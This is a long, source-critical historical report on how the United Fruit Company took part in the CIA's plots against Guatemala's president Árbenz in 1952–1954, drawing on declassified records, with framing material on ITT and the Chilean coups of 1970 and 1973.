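# Corporations as participants in coups: United Fruit in Guatemala and ITT in Chile

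## The two coups, the two companies and the surviving records

In 1954 the United States government worked in secret against Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, and in the early 1970s it did the same against Chile's, Salvador Allende. Two large American companies with property in those countries, the United Fruit Company in Guatemala and the International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation (ITT) in Chile, also wanted the presidents out of office. Both companies have since become bywords for business that topples governments. There is no serious doubt that they wanted this outcome, but the evidence of what they did to bring it about is uneven. The evidence on ITT is strongest for 1970, when the company tried to keep Allende from winning the presidency, and much thinner for the 1973 coup that ended his government.

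### The two coups

Árbenz was an army officer who had helped to overthrow a military government in October 1944. He won the election of 1950, took office in March 1951 and in 1952 signed Decree 900, a land reform that affected United Fruit's estates. The American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) then armed, paid and trained about 480 exiles under Carlos Castillo Armas, a Guatemalan colonel who had once run the military academy. They crossed into Guatemala on 18 June 1954 and lost most of their engagements. But air raids, propaganda and fear of an American invasion weakened the regular army's resolve, and it eventually refused to fight. Árbenz resigned on 27 June. After a series of short-lived juntas, Castillo Armas took charge on 8 July. He became president in September, undid the land reform, banned the opposition parties, and imprisoned and executed supporters of Árbenz. A member of his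 guard killed him in 1957. A civil war lasted from 1960 to 1996.

Allende, a Socialist who called himself a Marxist, was running for the presidency for the fourth time in 1970. On 4 September he came first with 36.3 percent of the vote, against 34.9 percent for the conservative Jorge Alessandri. Since nobody had a majority, the constitution left the choice between the two men to the Chilean Congress, which was to meet on 24 October. President Nixon's administration spent those seven weeks trying to keep Allende from office, and its efforts included encouraging Chilean officers to seize power. On 22 October plotters fatally shot the army's commander-in-chief, General René Schneider, while trying to kidnap him. Congress still confirmed Allende. He had governed for almost three years when the armed forces under General Augusto Pinochet overthrew him on 11 September 1973. He killed himself that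 day. The junta closed Congress, censored the press and jailed Allende's supporters. Washington recognized it within two weeks.

Loose writing about ITT often confuses the events of 1970 with the coup of 1973. The main public source is *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a staff report for the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies under Senator Frank Church. The report found no evidence of direct covert American involvement in the 1973 coup. It did find that the United States had tried to promote a coup in 1970, had paid Allende's opponents throughout his term, and had stayed in contact with officers who were plotting against him. Nearly everything it says about ITT concerns 1970. Before that year's election, CIA officers advised the company on how to get money to Alessandri's campaign, and afterward they asked it to help put economic pressure on Chile.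 The exception is the money that both ITT and the US government sent to people connected with the newspaper *El Mercurio*, which the report says continued after Allende took office.

### The two companies

United Fruit grew bananas in Latin America and sold them in the United States and Europe. It was formed by a merger in 1899, and by 1930 it had $215 million in capital and about 67,000 employees. In the 1930s it owned about 3.5 million acres in Central America and the Caribbean. In Guatemala it was the largest landowner and employer, and it controlled the railways, docks and communication systems. It owed much of this position to concessions from dictators. Jorge Ubico, who ruled from 1931 to 1944, gave the company 200,000 hectares of public land and exempted it from taxes. Any later government that intended to redistribute idle land was bound to come into conflict with the company.

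ITT had started with telephone companies abroad and grown into a conglomerate, one of the largest corporations in the United States. Its main asset in Chile was Chiltelco, the national telephone company, which Allende intended to bring under Chilean ownership. ITT was one of several American companies with a great deal to lose in Chile, but it did not dominate the country as United Fruit dominated the Guatemalan lowlands. The Chilean economy depended more on copper, which brought in four-fifths of the country's foreign exchange, according to the Church Committee's staff, who also reported that American firms controlled 80 percent of copper production. American direct investment in Chile stood at $1.1 billion in 1970.

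### Covert action and who approved it

The CIA has two main jobs abroad: gathering intelligence and carrying out covert action, which means secretly trying to influence events in another country while hiding the US government's role. The official definition of covert action dates from a June 1948 directive by the National Security Council (NSC), the president's body for foreign and military policy. The State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions* says the directive covered propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage and help for guerrillas and exile groups, but not espionage or open combat by regular forces. Planners had to arrange each operation so that, if it was discovered, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility". The CIA got the work partly because it controlled money that it could spend without vouchers.

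Coups are a small part of covert action, at least by cost. According to the Church Committee, between 1963 and 1973 the CIA spent about $8 million in Chile on election propaganda and support for political parties, another $4.3 million on propaganda and the mass media, and less than $200,000 on promoting a military coup. An operation's budget is therefore a poor guide to how serious it was.

Covert action and spying can be hard to tell apart. When the CIA gives a party money to campaign with, that is covert action, but when it pays someone inside the same party to report on its affairs, that is intelligence collection. A firm that lets an intelligence officer pose as one of its employees, or passes on what its managers hear, may therefore never take part in covert action as officially defined. The committees that approved covert actions would then have had no reason to discuss the firm's help,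 and their papers would not mention it.

Approval of covert operations was loose in the early 1950s. When President Truman left office in January 1953, only the president and the CIA director had authority to order or curtail one. The Psychological Strategy Board, which coordinated propaganda and similar work under the NSC, decided to go ahead against Árbenz at an informal meeting on 12 August 1953. George A. Morgan, the board's acting director, noted in *Memorandum for the Record* that it had authorized the CIA director to proceed with high priority and to call on the departments of State and Defense for support. The operation was PBSUCCESS, the successor to a 1952 plan called PBFORTUNE. It had been under way for seven months when President Eisenhower approved a general rule, NSC 5412, on 15 March 1954. The rule required representatives of the president and of the secretaries of State and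 Defense to approve major covert programs in advance.

By 1970 the CIA director needed a standing committee's approval for every major or politically sensitive operation. Nixon had renamed the committee the 40 Committee that February, after the number of the memorandum that set out its duties. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, chaired it. The other members were the attorney general, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA director and a senior official each from State and Defense. Under the CIA's own instructions, the ambassador in the country concerned should ordinarily agree to an operation as well.

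In practice, only about a quarter of the CIA's covert projects went to the committee, since the agency could approve cheap or low-risk ones itself. Telephone calls soon replaced formal meetings, with a CIA officer on loan to the NSC staff collecting the members' votes. Between March 1970 and October 1973 the committee authorized $8.8 million for Chile, of which the CIA spent $6.5 million. The president could also bypass the committee, as Nixon did on 15 September 1970 when he told the CIA director, Richard Helms, to promote a coup in Chile without informing the State Department, the Defense Department or the ambassador. The matter never came before the committee, so its minutes are an incomplete record even of the president's orders.

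### Forms of company involvement

A company described as "behind" a coup may have done anything from writing to a senator to sending a shipload of rifles. This report distinguishes six forms of involvement, ordered from weakest to strongest, and the later sections use them to state what the evidence proves about each company.

1. **Persuading officials.** The company presses ministers, legislators or diplomats to act against the foreign government, directly or through the press. Much of this is ordinary lobbying.
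2. **Offering money.** It proposes to pay for a secret operation, whether or not the agency accepts.
3. **Paying local politicians.** It funds a candidate, a party or a newspaper in the country itself, with or without an agency's help.
4. **Lending cover, transport or information.** Intelligence officers pose as its staff, its ships or trains carry people and weapons, or its managers report what they learn.
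5. **Planning with an agency.** Its people help to decide what an operation will do, and when.
6. **Taking part in the overthrow.** It knowingly supplies arms, men or pay to those who seize power.

The list is ordered by closeness to the seizure of power, not by effect, since a single borrowed ship might matter more than years of lobbying. One form of participation does not imply another. If a company offers money and is refused, the offer is good evidence of what its directors were willing to do, but not that they changed anything. Money for a party's election campaign remains a payment to local politicians even if that party later welcomes a coup. The list excludes wanting a coup or gaining by it afterwards, because these may point to a motive but are not acts.

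### The records and their gaps

In 1983 the State Department published a volume of documents on Latin America in the Eisenhower years that did not document the CIA's role in the fall of Árbenz in Guatemala. The historian who compiled it had seen some of the agency's files and included references to the operation, but the officials who reviewed the text for secrecy refused to release those references. The department published the volume without warning readers that anything was missing. Partly because of the hostile reviews that followed, Congress passed a law in 1991 that requires the department's documentary series to be thorough and accurate.

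The replacement is the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952-1954. Guatemala* (2003), which prints 287 documents. Reviewers withheld two documents entirely and cut a paragraph or more from nine. In 190 others, about two-thirds of the total, they made small deletions, mostly of names and places. The editors were confident that the volume still gives an accurate account of American policy. That is probably fair, but the deletions matter more for studying the companies' role, which depends heavily on names.

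A status report of October 1953, printed by the State Department as *Memorandum for the Record*, shows that the CIA had asked its director of security for background on key figures in business and industry who could give "technical guidance and operational support" for economic warfare against Guatemala. The results served as clearances for PBSUCCESS. Reviewers removed fourteen and a half lines where the names should follow, so the printed text doesn't show whether they included anyone from United Fruit. The project's name is also blanked out in the board's authorization of August 1953. It can be identified only from a CIA covering note, quoted in the State Department's *Guatemala, 1952–1954*, which equates the project with PBSUCCESS.

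The State Department's *Sources* for the volume lists CIA files, mostly from the directorate that ran the operation, and papers from Eisenhower's presidential library, but no company archive. United Fruit therefore appears where an American official had reason to mention it, and these records show little of what its directors discussed among themselves.

The other main source is Nick Cullather's *Operation PBSUCCESS* (1994), a history produced by the CIA's History Staff. It is indispensable, but it is not a fully independent check on the documents. The State Department's editors cite it when they write that United Fruit financially backed the would-be rebels of 1952.

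Chile is better documented because two Senate inquiries investigated while the events were recent. A subcommittee on multinational corporations investigated ITT in 1973, and the Church Committee's staff followed in 1975 with access to documents from the CIA, the NSC and the departments of State and Defense. The staff still called their findings tentative. They left out most Chilean names to protect sources, and they had not yet received the minutes of two interdepartmental groups that discussed policy toward Chile in August 1970. According to a note in a later reprint of the Church Committee report, new information had since come in about multinational companies' role in Chile's 1964 election.

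The State Department published its own volume on Chile only in 2014, after a thirteen-year review. The National Security Archive, a private research group that collects declassified documents, puts the number of records in it at some 366 in *Kissinger and Chile*. The State Department's *Preface* to the volume lists one document withheld, 55 with cuts of a paragraph or more and 112 with smaller cuts. A smaller share of the documents has cuts than in the Guatemala volume, but the cuts are larger. The editors also drew on Nixon's White House tapes, which are of little help with ITT's dealings before the election because Nixon did not install the recording system until February 1971, three months after Allende's inauguration.

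## United Fruit's quarrel with Guatemala and its lobbying in Washington

### Bananas, the railway and the port

To get bananas from Guatemala to Boston before they spoiled, United Fruit owned or controlled nearly every step. It grew the fruit on two large estates, Tiquisate near the Pacific and Bananera on the Atlantic side. A railway it controlled, the International Railways of Central America, carried the crop to Puerto Barrios, and United Fruit's ships took it north. Guatemalan coffee growers and importers had to use the same railway, port and ships. In a secret 1952 estimate, later published by the State Department, U.S. intelligence analysts described the railway as the country's only effective transport system and the fleet as having a virtual monopoly of its overseas trade.

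Guatemalans resented the railway's freight rates. Fisher's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the Guatemalan ambassador, Guillermo Toriello, told the State Department in March 1953 that United Fruit paid $75 to send a carload of bananas by rail while Guatemalans paid $575 a car, and that his government was building a highway to the Atlantic to compete with the railway. These are one side's figures, but even LIFE's *The Red Outpost in Central America* (1953), which blamed Communists for the company's troubles, repeated the complaint that the railway gave "more consideration to a banana than to a Guatemalan".

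Some common claims overstate United Fruit's holdings in Guatemala. Its land at Tiquisate (about 300,000 acres) and Bananera (about 263,000) made up 2 percent of the country's roughly 27 million acres. Jacobin's *Chiquita Must Pay for Its Crimes in Latin America* (2024) puts the share at more than 40 percent. Forty percent would be almost 11 million acres, three times what the company owned in all of Central America and the Caribbean in the 1930s. Raymond Leddy, who handled Central America at the State Department, described the electric utility as a wholly owned subsidiary of a different American firm in a May 1953 memorandum, which the College of Wooster has put online. Cullather's *Secret History* (1999), the published edition of his CIA study, lists the utility among the firms that United Fruit controlled.

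### The labour code and the storms of 1951

Under Ubico, United Fruit could set wages and working conditions on its estates without interference. He also released the company from a contract to build a Pacific port, which would have given exporters another route to the sea. The officers and students who carried out the 1944 revolution promised to end "economic colonialism", and analysts in 1952 thought they meant United Fruit in particular.

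The first serious clash was over labour. In 1947 President Juan José Arévalo signed a code that gave industrial workers the right to organize and counted any estate with 500 or more employees as an industry. The code also covered the larger Guatemalan-owned plantations and the state's own farms, but United Fruit called it discriminatory and the American embassy agreed. Workers at both of the company's estates went on strike. According to Cullather, the company wanted the embassy to negotiate for it, though it had never before asked for official American help. The embassy's first secretary said that rough handling of a Guatemalan company was no American concern, "but if they handle an American company roughly it is our business".

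United Fruit paid more than other employers in the area, but its own public relations adviser, Edward Bernays, described it as a poor manager of people. The company had hired Bernays in the early 1940s, and he toured its plantations in Guatemala and Honduras in 1947. In his memoir, *Biography of an Idea*, he wrote that it treated its native farm workers as "human machines" and that the Southerners it recruited as staff brought their racial prejudices with them. He sent the company a long report proposing changes and got no reply.

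In September 1951 windstorms flattened much of Tiquisate. The company suspended about 4,000 of the 7,000 workers there and refused to replant until the government gave assurances about labour costs. Cullather writes that the company's vice president, Walter Turnbull, demanded that Árbenz agree to no wage increases for three years and exempt the company from the labour code. A labour court ordered the company to take the workers back with pay. It refused, and the court seized some of its property to cover the wages.

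On 11 March 1952, the American intelligence agencies issued NIE-62, a joint estimate of Guatemala's prospects. NIE-62 stated that future political developments would "depend in large measure" on the conflict between Guatemala and United Fruit, but its reasoning focused on Communist influence rather than the company's interests. If the company gave in, the agencies argued, Árbenz would gain prestige and the unions, under Communist influence, would turn on other American firms, probably starting with the railway. If the company left the country, the economy would suffer, though probably not enough in 1952 to endanger the government unless coffee failed as well. The agencies expected Communist influence to grow in either case. The State Department's intelligence adviser dissented on one point, arguing that an economic crisis might instead force Árbenz to turn against the Communists to save himself.

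The analysts treated the company as a factor in the spread of Communism, the subject of their first three conclusions. They didn't discuss what its property was worth or how to protect it. They called the dispute "a natural consequence of the Revolution of 1944", which Communists had made worse for their own purposes. The dispute they described was over wages, since the land reform was still three months away. Bernays recalled that the Guatemalan government gave way that month and offered the company the labour contract it wanted.

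### Decree 900 and the price of the land

Decree 900, the land reform of 17 June 1952, allowed the government to take idle land from estates of more than 223 acres and distribute it in plots of 8 to 33 acres. The new holders would pay 3 to 5 percent of the assessed value each year. Former owners were compensated with 25-year bonds that paid 3 percent interest, in the amount they had declared their land to be worth for tax. This was a problem for United Fruit, which had long reported only a fraction of what its land and exports were worth.

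The government announced the first seizure, of 225,000 acres at Tiquisate, in February 1953. Land planted with bananas was exempt. TIME's *Guatemala Expropriation* accounted for 224,000 of the acres: 125,000 of woods and brush, 87,000 that the company leased to others for cattle and crops, and 12,000 that it lent to its workers for corn and beans. By this count, lessees and workers were already using 44 percent of the "idle" land, though not for the company's own crops.

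The final order covered 233,973 acres. TIME reported in 1953 that the government offered $594,572 in bonds, or $2.54 an acre. The company's unofficial valuation at the time was $11.5 million, about $49 an acre. A year later, TIME reported that the United States had presented a formal claim on the company's behalf for $15,854,849. This was almost $68 an acre, 38 percent more than the company's earlier valuation of the same land.

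The second seizure was at Bananera in August 1953. Citing the company's acting manager, Ambassador Rudolf Schoenfeld reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in Guatemala to the Department of State* that the order took 174,000 acres, of which 138,000 were forest and 25,000 abandoned banana land. It left the company 89,000 acres, although the uses he lists for them add up to only 74,000. Bernays reports an offer of $557,000 for the seized land and a valuation of $3.5 million, presumably the company's.

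| | Tiquisate | Bananera | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acres taken | 233,973 | 174,000 | 407,973 |
| Bonds offered | $594,572 | $557,000 | $1,151,572 |
| Offer per acre | $2.54 | $3.20 | $2.82 |
| Higher valuation | $15,854,849 | $3,500,000 | $19,354,849 |
| Higher valuation per acre | $67.76 | $20.11 | $47.44 |
| Valuation divided by offer | 26.7 | 6.3 | 16.8 |

Cullather writes that in February 1953 the government took a quarter of a million acres appraised at just over $1 million, and that United Fruit claimed nearly $20 million. Those sums are far too high for the February seizure alone but fit the totals for the two seizures, which may explain why published accounts differ. Together, the two orders took nearly three-quarters of the company's land in Guatemala.

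Toriello defended the offer by arguing that an owner's tax declaration is a fair price. He told the State Department that the government had taken some of his land too, and he thought the same rule should apply to the company. His argument is a good one, because either Tiquisate was worth 27 times its declared value and the company had underpaid its taxes for years, or the company's claim was inflated. The gap could also mean that the declarations were simply old, but the company had been content to pay tax on them.

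The company had two better points. First, Panama disease, a fungus, ruins banana land over time, so a grower needs reserve tracts to move to, and a law that classed them as idle would slowly shrink the business. Second, the bonds were worth less than their face value. Eisenhower noted in his memoir, *Mandate for Change* (1963), that holders could not sell them. Even an investor who trusted Guatemala to pay would have discounted them, because at a discount rate of 6 percent, a 25-year bond paying 3 percent is worth about 62 cents on the dollar. But this discount accounts for only a small part of the gap, and most of the quarrel was over the valuation.

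Eisenhower also called the seizure discriminatory and wrote that two-thirds of all the land taken under the law belonged to United Fruit. But the reform reached as many as 1,700 estates, and because it targeted unused land, the largest owners of such land were bound to lose the most.

The State Department took up the company's case through the usual diplomatic channels. On 25 March 1953 John Moors Cabot, the assistant secretary for Latin America, handed Toriello a note on the expropriation. The American position, as Leddy summarized it that May, was that compensation should be "prompt, adequate and effective", a standard that Secretary of State Cordell Hull had applied to Mexico's seizure of American oil companies in 1938. The formal claim followed on 20 April 1954. Bernays says the company had filed it with the department in March 1953, but Leddy's statement two months later that it had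 not yet done so is better evidence.

The Psychological Strategy Board approved PBSUCCESS, the operation to overthrow Árbenz, on 12 August 1953. The Guatemalan land office notified United Fruit of the second seizure, at Bananera, the same day, so that seizure is very unlikely to have prompted the approval, and the formal claim came eight months later. Of the company's grievances, only the Tiquisate seizure and the older labour disputes came early enough to have prompted the approval.

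American officials insisted that Communism was the issue. Cabot told Toriello that the expropriation was a "subsidiary" problem, which they could settle without much difficulty once Guatemala had dealt with the Communists in its government. Shortly before the coup, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said the problem would remain even if "they gave a gold piece for every banana", a remark reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal (2004). Such public statements deserve some suspicion, because in May 1954 the new American ambassador, John Peurifoy, advised the department to "play down fruit company problem for present and concentrate on Commie issue", in a telegram quoted in a student essay published by the College of Wooster. NIE-62 also put Communism first, and it is better evidence of what officials believed because it was written in secret for other officials, with no public to reassure.

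### Bernays and the press

Samuel Zemurray, who had taken over United Fruit in 1933, knew from experience that a change of government could help a banana company. Before the First World War, when he ran a rival firm in Honduras, an American bank loan had threatened his duty-free concession. Bernays writes that Zemurray plotted with a former president, Manuel Bonilla, whose 600 men then took the capital. This shows that Zemurray was familiar with the idea of overthrowing a government to protect his business, but it doesn't implicate him in the 1954 coup.

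Bernays handled publicity for United Fruit. In the 1940s he ran its Middle America Information Bureau, which wrote to 25,000 "group leaders and opinion molders" about the region. In 1950 he turned his attention to Communism in Guatemala. That January the *New York Herald Tribune* sent a reporter, Fitzhugh Turner, to the country. Turner's articles described Communist sympathizers in government but called Guatemalan leftism Latin rather than Russian. Bernays proposed mailing a similar article from *The Nation* to 100,000 liberals because he thought liberals would be decisive, and Zemurray agreed. In the autumn Bernays pressed for publicity in several outlets at once, but the company decided to wait.

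Iran's seizure of British oil properties in 1951 gave Edward Bernays, United Fruit's publicist, a new argument. In late April he met Arthur Hays Sulzberger, the publisher of the *New York Times*, and told him about Guatemala and the company's fear of expropriation. Sulzberger wrote back on 15 May that coverage was under way. The paper's correspondent Crede Calhoun wrote a series of articles, and by mid-July *Time*, *Newsweek* and several other magazines had covered the subject.

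The best-known part of the campaign was a two-week tour of the region in January 1952. United Fruit paid for a group of journalists to go, and its head of publicity, Edmund Whitman, hosted them. Bernays names eleven guests, among them the publisher of *Newsweek*, the foreign editor of the Scripps-Howard newspapers and a contributing editor of *Time*. He insists that they could go where they liked and talk to anyone. They met presidents, ambassadors and businessmen. Ludwell Denny of Scripps-Howard returned and wrote about Guatemalan efforts to stir up hatred of American business. A second group of journalists went after Peurifoy's appointment in 1953, and Bernays says it too produced a flood of stories.

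After reading a short news item about a Communist institute in Prague that trained Latin Americans, he also arranged for a journalist in Vienna to investigate it and gave the findings to the *Times*' foreign editor. The *Times* published them on 7 October 1953 under its own reporter's byline, as an account of a "school for Red agents". Readers were not told that United Fruit's adviser had commissioned the research.

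The evidence that the campaign worked comes mostly from Bernays, a publicist describing his own success. The meetings and trips are believable because he gives names and dates, but it is much harder to know what would have happened without them. Sulzberger, for example, had been to Guatemala himself in 1949 or 1950, seen an anti-American demonstration there and looked into the matter on his own. Not every reporter followed the company's line, either. Bernays admits that Sidney Gruson and Herbert Matthews of the *Times* both thought Guatemala was not going Communist. He also complains that Americans kept worrying more about China and eastern Europe.

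Some evidence from people other than Bernays suggests that the American press coverage worried the Guatemalan government, whatever its effect on opinion in the United States. Will Lissner, a *Times* reporter, told Bernays that American publicity was part of the reason Guatemala gave way on the labour contract in March 1952. A year later Toriello complained to Cabot about a press campaign against his country.

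American officials had their own sources, and some officials were alarmed before the campaign got going. Cullather found that the office in charge of covert operations was already worried about Communist activity in Guatemala in August 1950, eight months before Bernays called on Sulzberger and well over a year before the first journalists' tour. Turner's articles had appeared by then, so the press may have contributed to the early alarm, but Bernays doesn't claim to have arranged those articles.

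### Congress and the hired lobbyists

Bernays also aimed his campaign at Congress. In 1951 he suggested that a distinguished lawyer write a brief against expropriation for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, though he doesn't claim that the company acted on this. After the first journalists' tour, Representatives John McCormack and Joseph Martin spoke about the danger in Guatemala. They led the Democrats and the Republicans in the House, so the company's case reached both parties. On 28 February 1952 the Boston Chamber of Commerce cited their speeches in a telegram to the secretary of state. But both men came from Massachusetts, where United Fruit had its headquarters, and they might have defended a large local employer without Bernays's campaign.

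In January 1954 Senator Alexander Wiley, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, gave a speech naming Communists in the Guatemalan government, and the American Legion distributed 300,000 copies. By then PBSUCCESS had been under way for five months. Congress never voted on the operation, so such speeches could at most make Árbenz's overthrow easier to defend.

The company hired Thomas Corcoran, a lawyer who had been one of Franklin Roosevelt's close aides and had friends throughout the government, to gain private access to officials. "Your problem is not with bananas," he told its executives. "You've got to handle your political problem." In May 1950 he met Thomas Mann, who headed the State Department's office for Central America, to discuss ways of getting a centrist elected president of Guatemala. This went beyond the common lobbying request that a government protect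 a client's property. Mann saw no need to act, since his colleagues thought Árbenz was an opportunist who would govern as a moderate. Corcoran also tried the CIA, which showed little interest without the State Department's approval. His first attempt failed, according to the CIA's own historian.

Bernays was surprised to learn that the company also paid Robert La Follette, the former Progressive and Republican senator from Wisconsin, but he doesn't explain what La Follette did. Spruille Braden's work for the company was more public. He had been Truman's assistant secretary of state for Latin America until 1947, and Bernays describes him as a "front lawyer" for the company with a phobia about Communism. In a speech at Dartmouth College in March 1953, Braden accused a Guatemalan diplomat of carrying Communist propaganda in Nicaragua. Toriello protested that the story was false. Cabot replied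 that Braden was no longer in the government and spoke only for himself. Cabot was right, but listeners who knew Braden as a former assistant secretary might still have thought he spoke for the government.

All of this lobbying was an attempt to persuade officials, the weakest of the six forms of involvement. It was expensive and persistent, and in 1950 it went as far as asking for help with a foreign election. Its clearest result was the State Department's formal claim for the land, which any large American firm in the same position could have expected.

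### Officials' ties to the company

Many writers explain American policy more simply, by saying that the men who made it had money in United Fruit. The evidence for these ties varies greatly between officials.

John Foster Dulles and his brother Allen, the CIA director, had both been partners in Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm with many corporate clients abroad. The Texas Observer (2006), drawing on the journalist Stephen Kinzer, reports that both brothers did legal work for United Fruit, and that Foster was one of its main legal advisers for decades and once negotiated an agreement with Guatemala for it. This is plausible because the firm did that kind of work. But legal fees earned years earlier would not have given either brother a financial interest in the company's land in 1954.

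Shares in United Fruit would have given the brothers such an interest, but the evidence that they owned any is poor. The Foreign Service Journal states that both brothers owned stock in the company. The Texas Observer says Allen owned "a big block" of it. The College of Wooster essay says he sat on the company's board while he ran the CIA. The accounts differ, and none cites a share register, a tax return or a company report. A seat on the board would have been especially hard to hide, because large companies publish the names of their directors. The brothers may have owned shares, but these accounts don't establish it. The essay's statement that Henry Cabot Lodge, Eisenhower's ambassador to the United Nations, was a major stockholder is also unproven, since it rests on a secondary history.

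John Moors Cabot, who ran Latin American policy in 1953, had a family link to United Fruit. His brother Thomas was briefly its president in the late 1940s. Bernays worked under Thomas and disliked him, mainly because he closed the Information Bureau. The Texas Observer's claim that a top State Department official had once been the company's president probably stems from Thomas's time there, since John never held the post. The family link gave John good reason to leave the expropriation to somebody else, but he handled it anyway. However, the record of his talk with Toriello doesn't show him putting the company first, since he told the ambassador that its land was a secondary matter.

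Bernays's memoir briefly mentions another tie. Ann Whitman, the wife of the company's head of publicity, travelled with the Bernays family on the 1947 tour and later became Eisenhower's personal secretary. She saw the president every working day, but nothing suggests she spoke to him about Guatemala.

The Texas Observer also writes that the head of the National Security Council was a former chairman of United Fruit. This seems to mean Robert Cutler, a Boston banker who ran the council's work as Eisenhower's special assistant. He later withdrew from a council discussion of the company, which suggests that he recognized a conflict of interest but not that he had been its chairman. According to Bernays, Zemurray was the one who moved from the company's presidency to its chairmanship in those years.

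## The CIA's plots of 1952 and 1954 and United Fruit's part in them

In 1950 Thomas Corcoran, United Fruit's lobbyist, asked the State Department and the CIA to do something about Guatemala's coming election, without success. Early in 1952 he went back to the CIA on behalf of a group of armed exiles, and this time the agency was interested. The plan that followed, PBFORTUNE, ended in October 1952 before the CIA's weapons reached the rebels. In a covering note quoted by the State Department, the CIA described PBSUCCESS, the operation that brought Árbenz down in 1954, as "formerly PBFORTUNE", but United Fruit probably did not have the same part in both. The evidence ties the company fairly closely to the first plot. During the second, the CIA kept the company's lobbyist at a distance and treated the company as an embarrassment.

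### Corcoran's approach

On 8 October 1952, the day PBFORTUNE ended, a CIA officer wrote a short summary of how it had started. *Foreign Relations, 1952-1954*, the State Department's volume on Guatemala, prints the summary with many of the names removed. Sometime before 12 March 1952, "Tom Corcoran" and a second man, whose name was withheld, approached the CIA's director, General Walter Bedell Smith, through Stuart Hedden, the agency's inspector general. They wanted help for a movement led by Castillo Armas and another opponent of Árbenz, Juan Córdova Cerna. Castillo Armas had already tried once on his own, attacking a military base in November 1950. He was wounded and imprisoned, escaped the following June, and was living in Honduras by 1952.

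The officer didn't note whom Corcoran represented. But United Fruit was paying him to deal with its political troubles in Guatemala, and he was almost certainly there for the company.

It is less clear that Corcoran gave the CIA the idea. On 26 January 1952, the agency's headquarters asked one of its stations for a "firm list" of "top flight Communists", in a telegram that The New York Times included in a selection of papers on the coup plot. The summary gives no exact date for Corcoran's visit, so the agency may have been thinking about Guatemala's future before he arrived.

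Smith sent an officer to find out more. In the second week of March the officer spoke to a man in New Orleans, who said that only he and one other person knew of the US government's interest. He had also ordered somebody in Mexico City to cooperate fully, and the CIA held talks there the next day. One person in this chain was then to return to La Lima, in Honduras, and collect information from Castillo Armas on the strength of the Guatemalan army and the opposition. A contact from San Salvador would pick up the first report and arrange for weekly reports after that.

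The reviewers removed every name here, along with a few words describing what the man was returning to in La Lima. But the organization had a chief in New Orleans, could give orders in Mexico City and kept a man in La Lima, so it looks very much like United Fruit. La Lima was the headquarters of the company's business in Honduras, and New Orleans was a major banana port. If it was United Fruit, then by the spring of 1952 a company employee was carrying information between the CIA and the leader of a planned revolt.

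Corcoran stayed in touch with the agency. In April he told Hedden that he had asked a Catholic monsignor to send a group of young American missionaries, recalled from China, to Guatemala. The monsignor wanted them to teach at home, and Corcoran suggested that he talk to General Smith about the danger to the Church in Latin America.

### An approval "by inference"

By July the CIA's Western Hemisphere Division had a plan from Castillo Armas. His men would invade by land from Mexico, El Salvador and Honduras and by sea at Puerto Barrios, the port from which United Fruit shipped its bananas, while supporters rose up inside the country. A memorandum of 9 July estimated that he needed $175,000 and that a second group, under Carlos Simmons in Guatemala City, needed $50,000. It proposed that the CIA supply weapons and the full $225,000, which the rebels would repay if they won, and that "other parties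 interested in the operation" arrange ships and aircraft. The memorandum did not name these parties, but United Fruit was the only interested party with a fleet.

The next day Allen Dulles, then the CIA's deputy director, went to the State Department with Hedden and two colleagues. They met Edward Miller, the assistant secretary for Latin America, his deputy Thomas Mann and a third official, Robert Joyce. One of the CIA men later wrote down, from memory, the three questions they had asked:

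1. Would the department like to see a different government in Guatemala?
2. Would it oppose a government established by force?
3. Did it want the CIA to take steps to bring about a change?

Miller and his colleagues answered yes to the first question and no to the second. They gave no clear answer to the third, but the CIA men took them to mean yes. A CIA chronology records that the State Department approved the project "by inference".

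Smith was unhappy with this and telephoned David Bruce, the under secretary of state. Dulles later indicated to his colleagues that Bruce's answer had been satisfactory, and in mid-August he told them they could go ahead. Bruce remembered some telephone conversations with Smith but did not recall saying anything that could be taken as approval.

President Truman may have given his own approval. Several American officials recalled that in early July Nicaragua's dictator, Anastasio Somoza, brought Truman's assistant military aide a plan to overthrow Árbenz, and that Truman ordered the CIA to act without telling the State Department. The State Department's editors found few documents on this stage. Somoza's visit came four months after Corcoran's, so even if Truman's order started the arms shipments, the CIA was already working with the rebels Corcoran had recommended.

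### Who was to pay

On 15 July, Dulles and Hedden talked with a man whom Hedden's memorandum calls only "T". The memorandum describes the conversation as if it concerned a business deal. The CIA men told T that they "looked with favor upon a change of management". They had no leaders or men to offer, and they thought "his clients" should pay because the clients' interests were at stake. The agency could help the clients find a seller for the "goods", or persuade friends with "inventory" to hand it over in return for a promise of later repayment.

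T replied that legal obstacles made it very difficult for his clients to put up money in advance, and asked whether the CIA would lend it. Dulles and Hedden put him off and suggested that his clients join a syndicate. T said he knew of a group that already had enough cash, and he arranged to bring his clients to New York to meet its head.

T sounds like Tommy Corcoran, a lawyer whose client, United Fruit, had a great deal at stake in Guatemala, but the identification is uncertain. A CIA memorandum of 21 July refers to several people by the initials of their surnames, such as S for Somoza and A for Árbenz, which would make Corcoran C. The Office of the Historian's *Index* to the volume also doesn't list Corcoran under this paper, though it lists him under three others on the two plots or United Fruit. If T was Corcoran, the conversation reverses the usual picture of a company buying a coup,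 because the CIA asked United Fruit to finance one and the company's lawyer explained why it couldn't pay yet.

On 21 July a CIA official told three men identified as M, M and J, probably Miller, Mann and Joyce, that the agency had given the rebels no cash. He doubted they needed any, because of "certain rich parties, whom I identified". So the State Department seems to have known who the backers were, but the official did not write down their names.

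Cullather found that United Fruit financially backed the rebels of 1952, so it could well have been one of these rich parties. But the money was slow to arrive. By 11 September one organizer, whose name the reviewers removed, had raised $38,000, about a sixth of what the CIA thought the revolt would cost. He was pinning his hopes on another person, also unnamed.

The planners may also have considered American businesses other than United Fruit. A CIA report on the military plans, dated 1 September, had a section on the "Suspension of Gasoline Deliveries to Guatemala by United States Oil Companies". The editors printed only the section's title, and the other papers contain no evidence that the oil companies had agreed to suspend deliveries.

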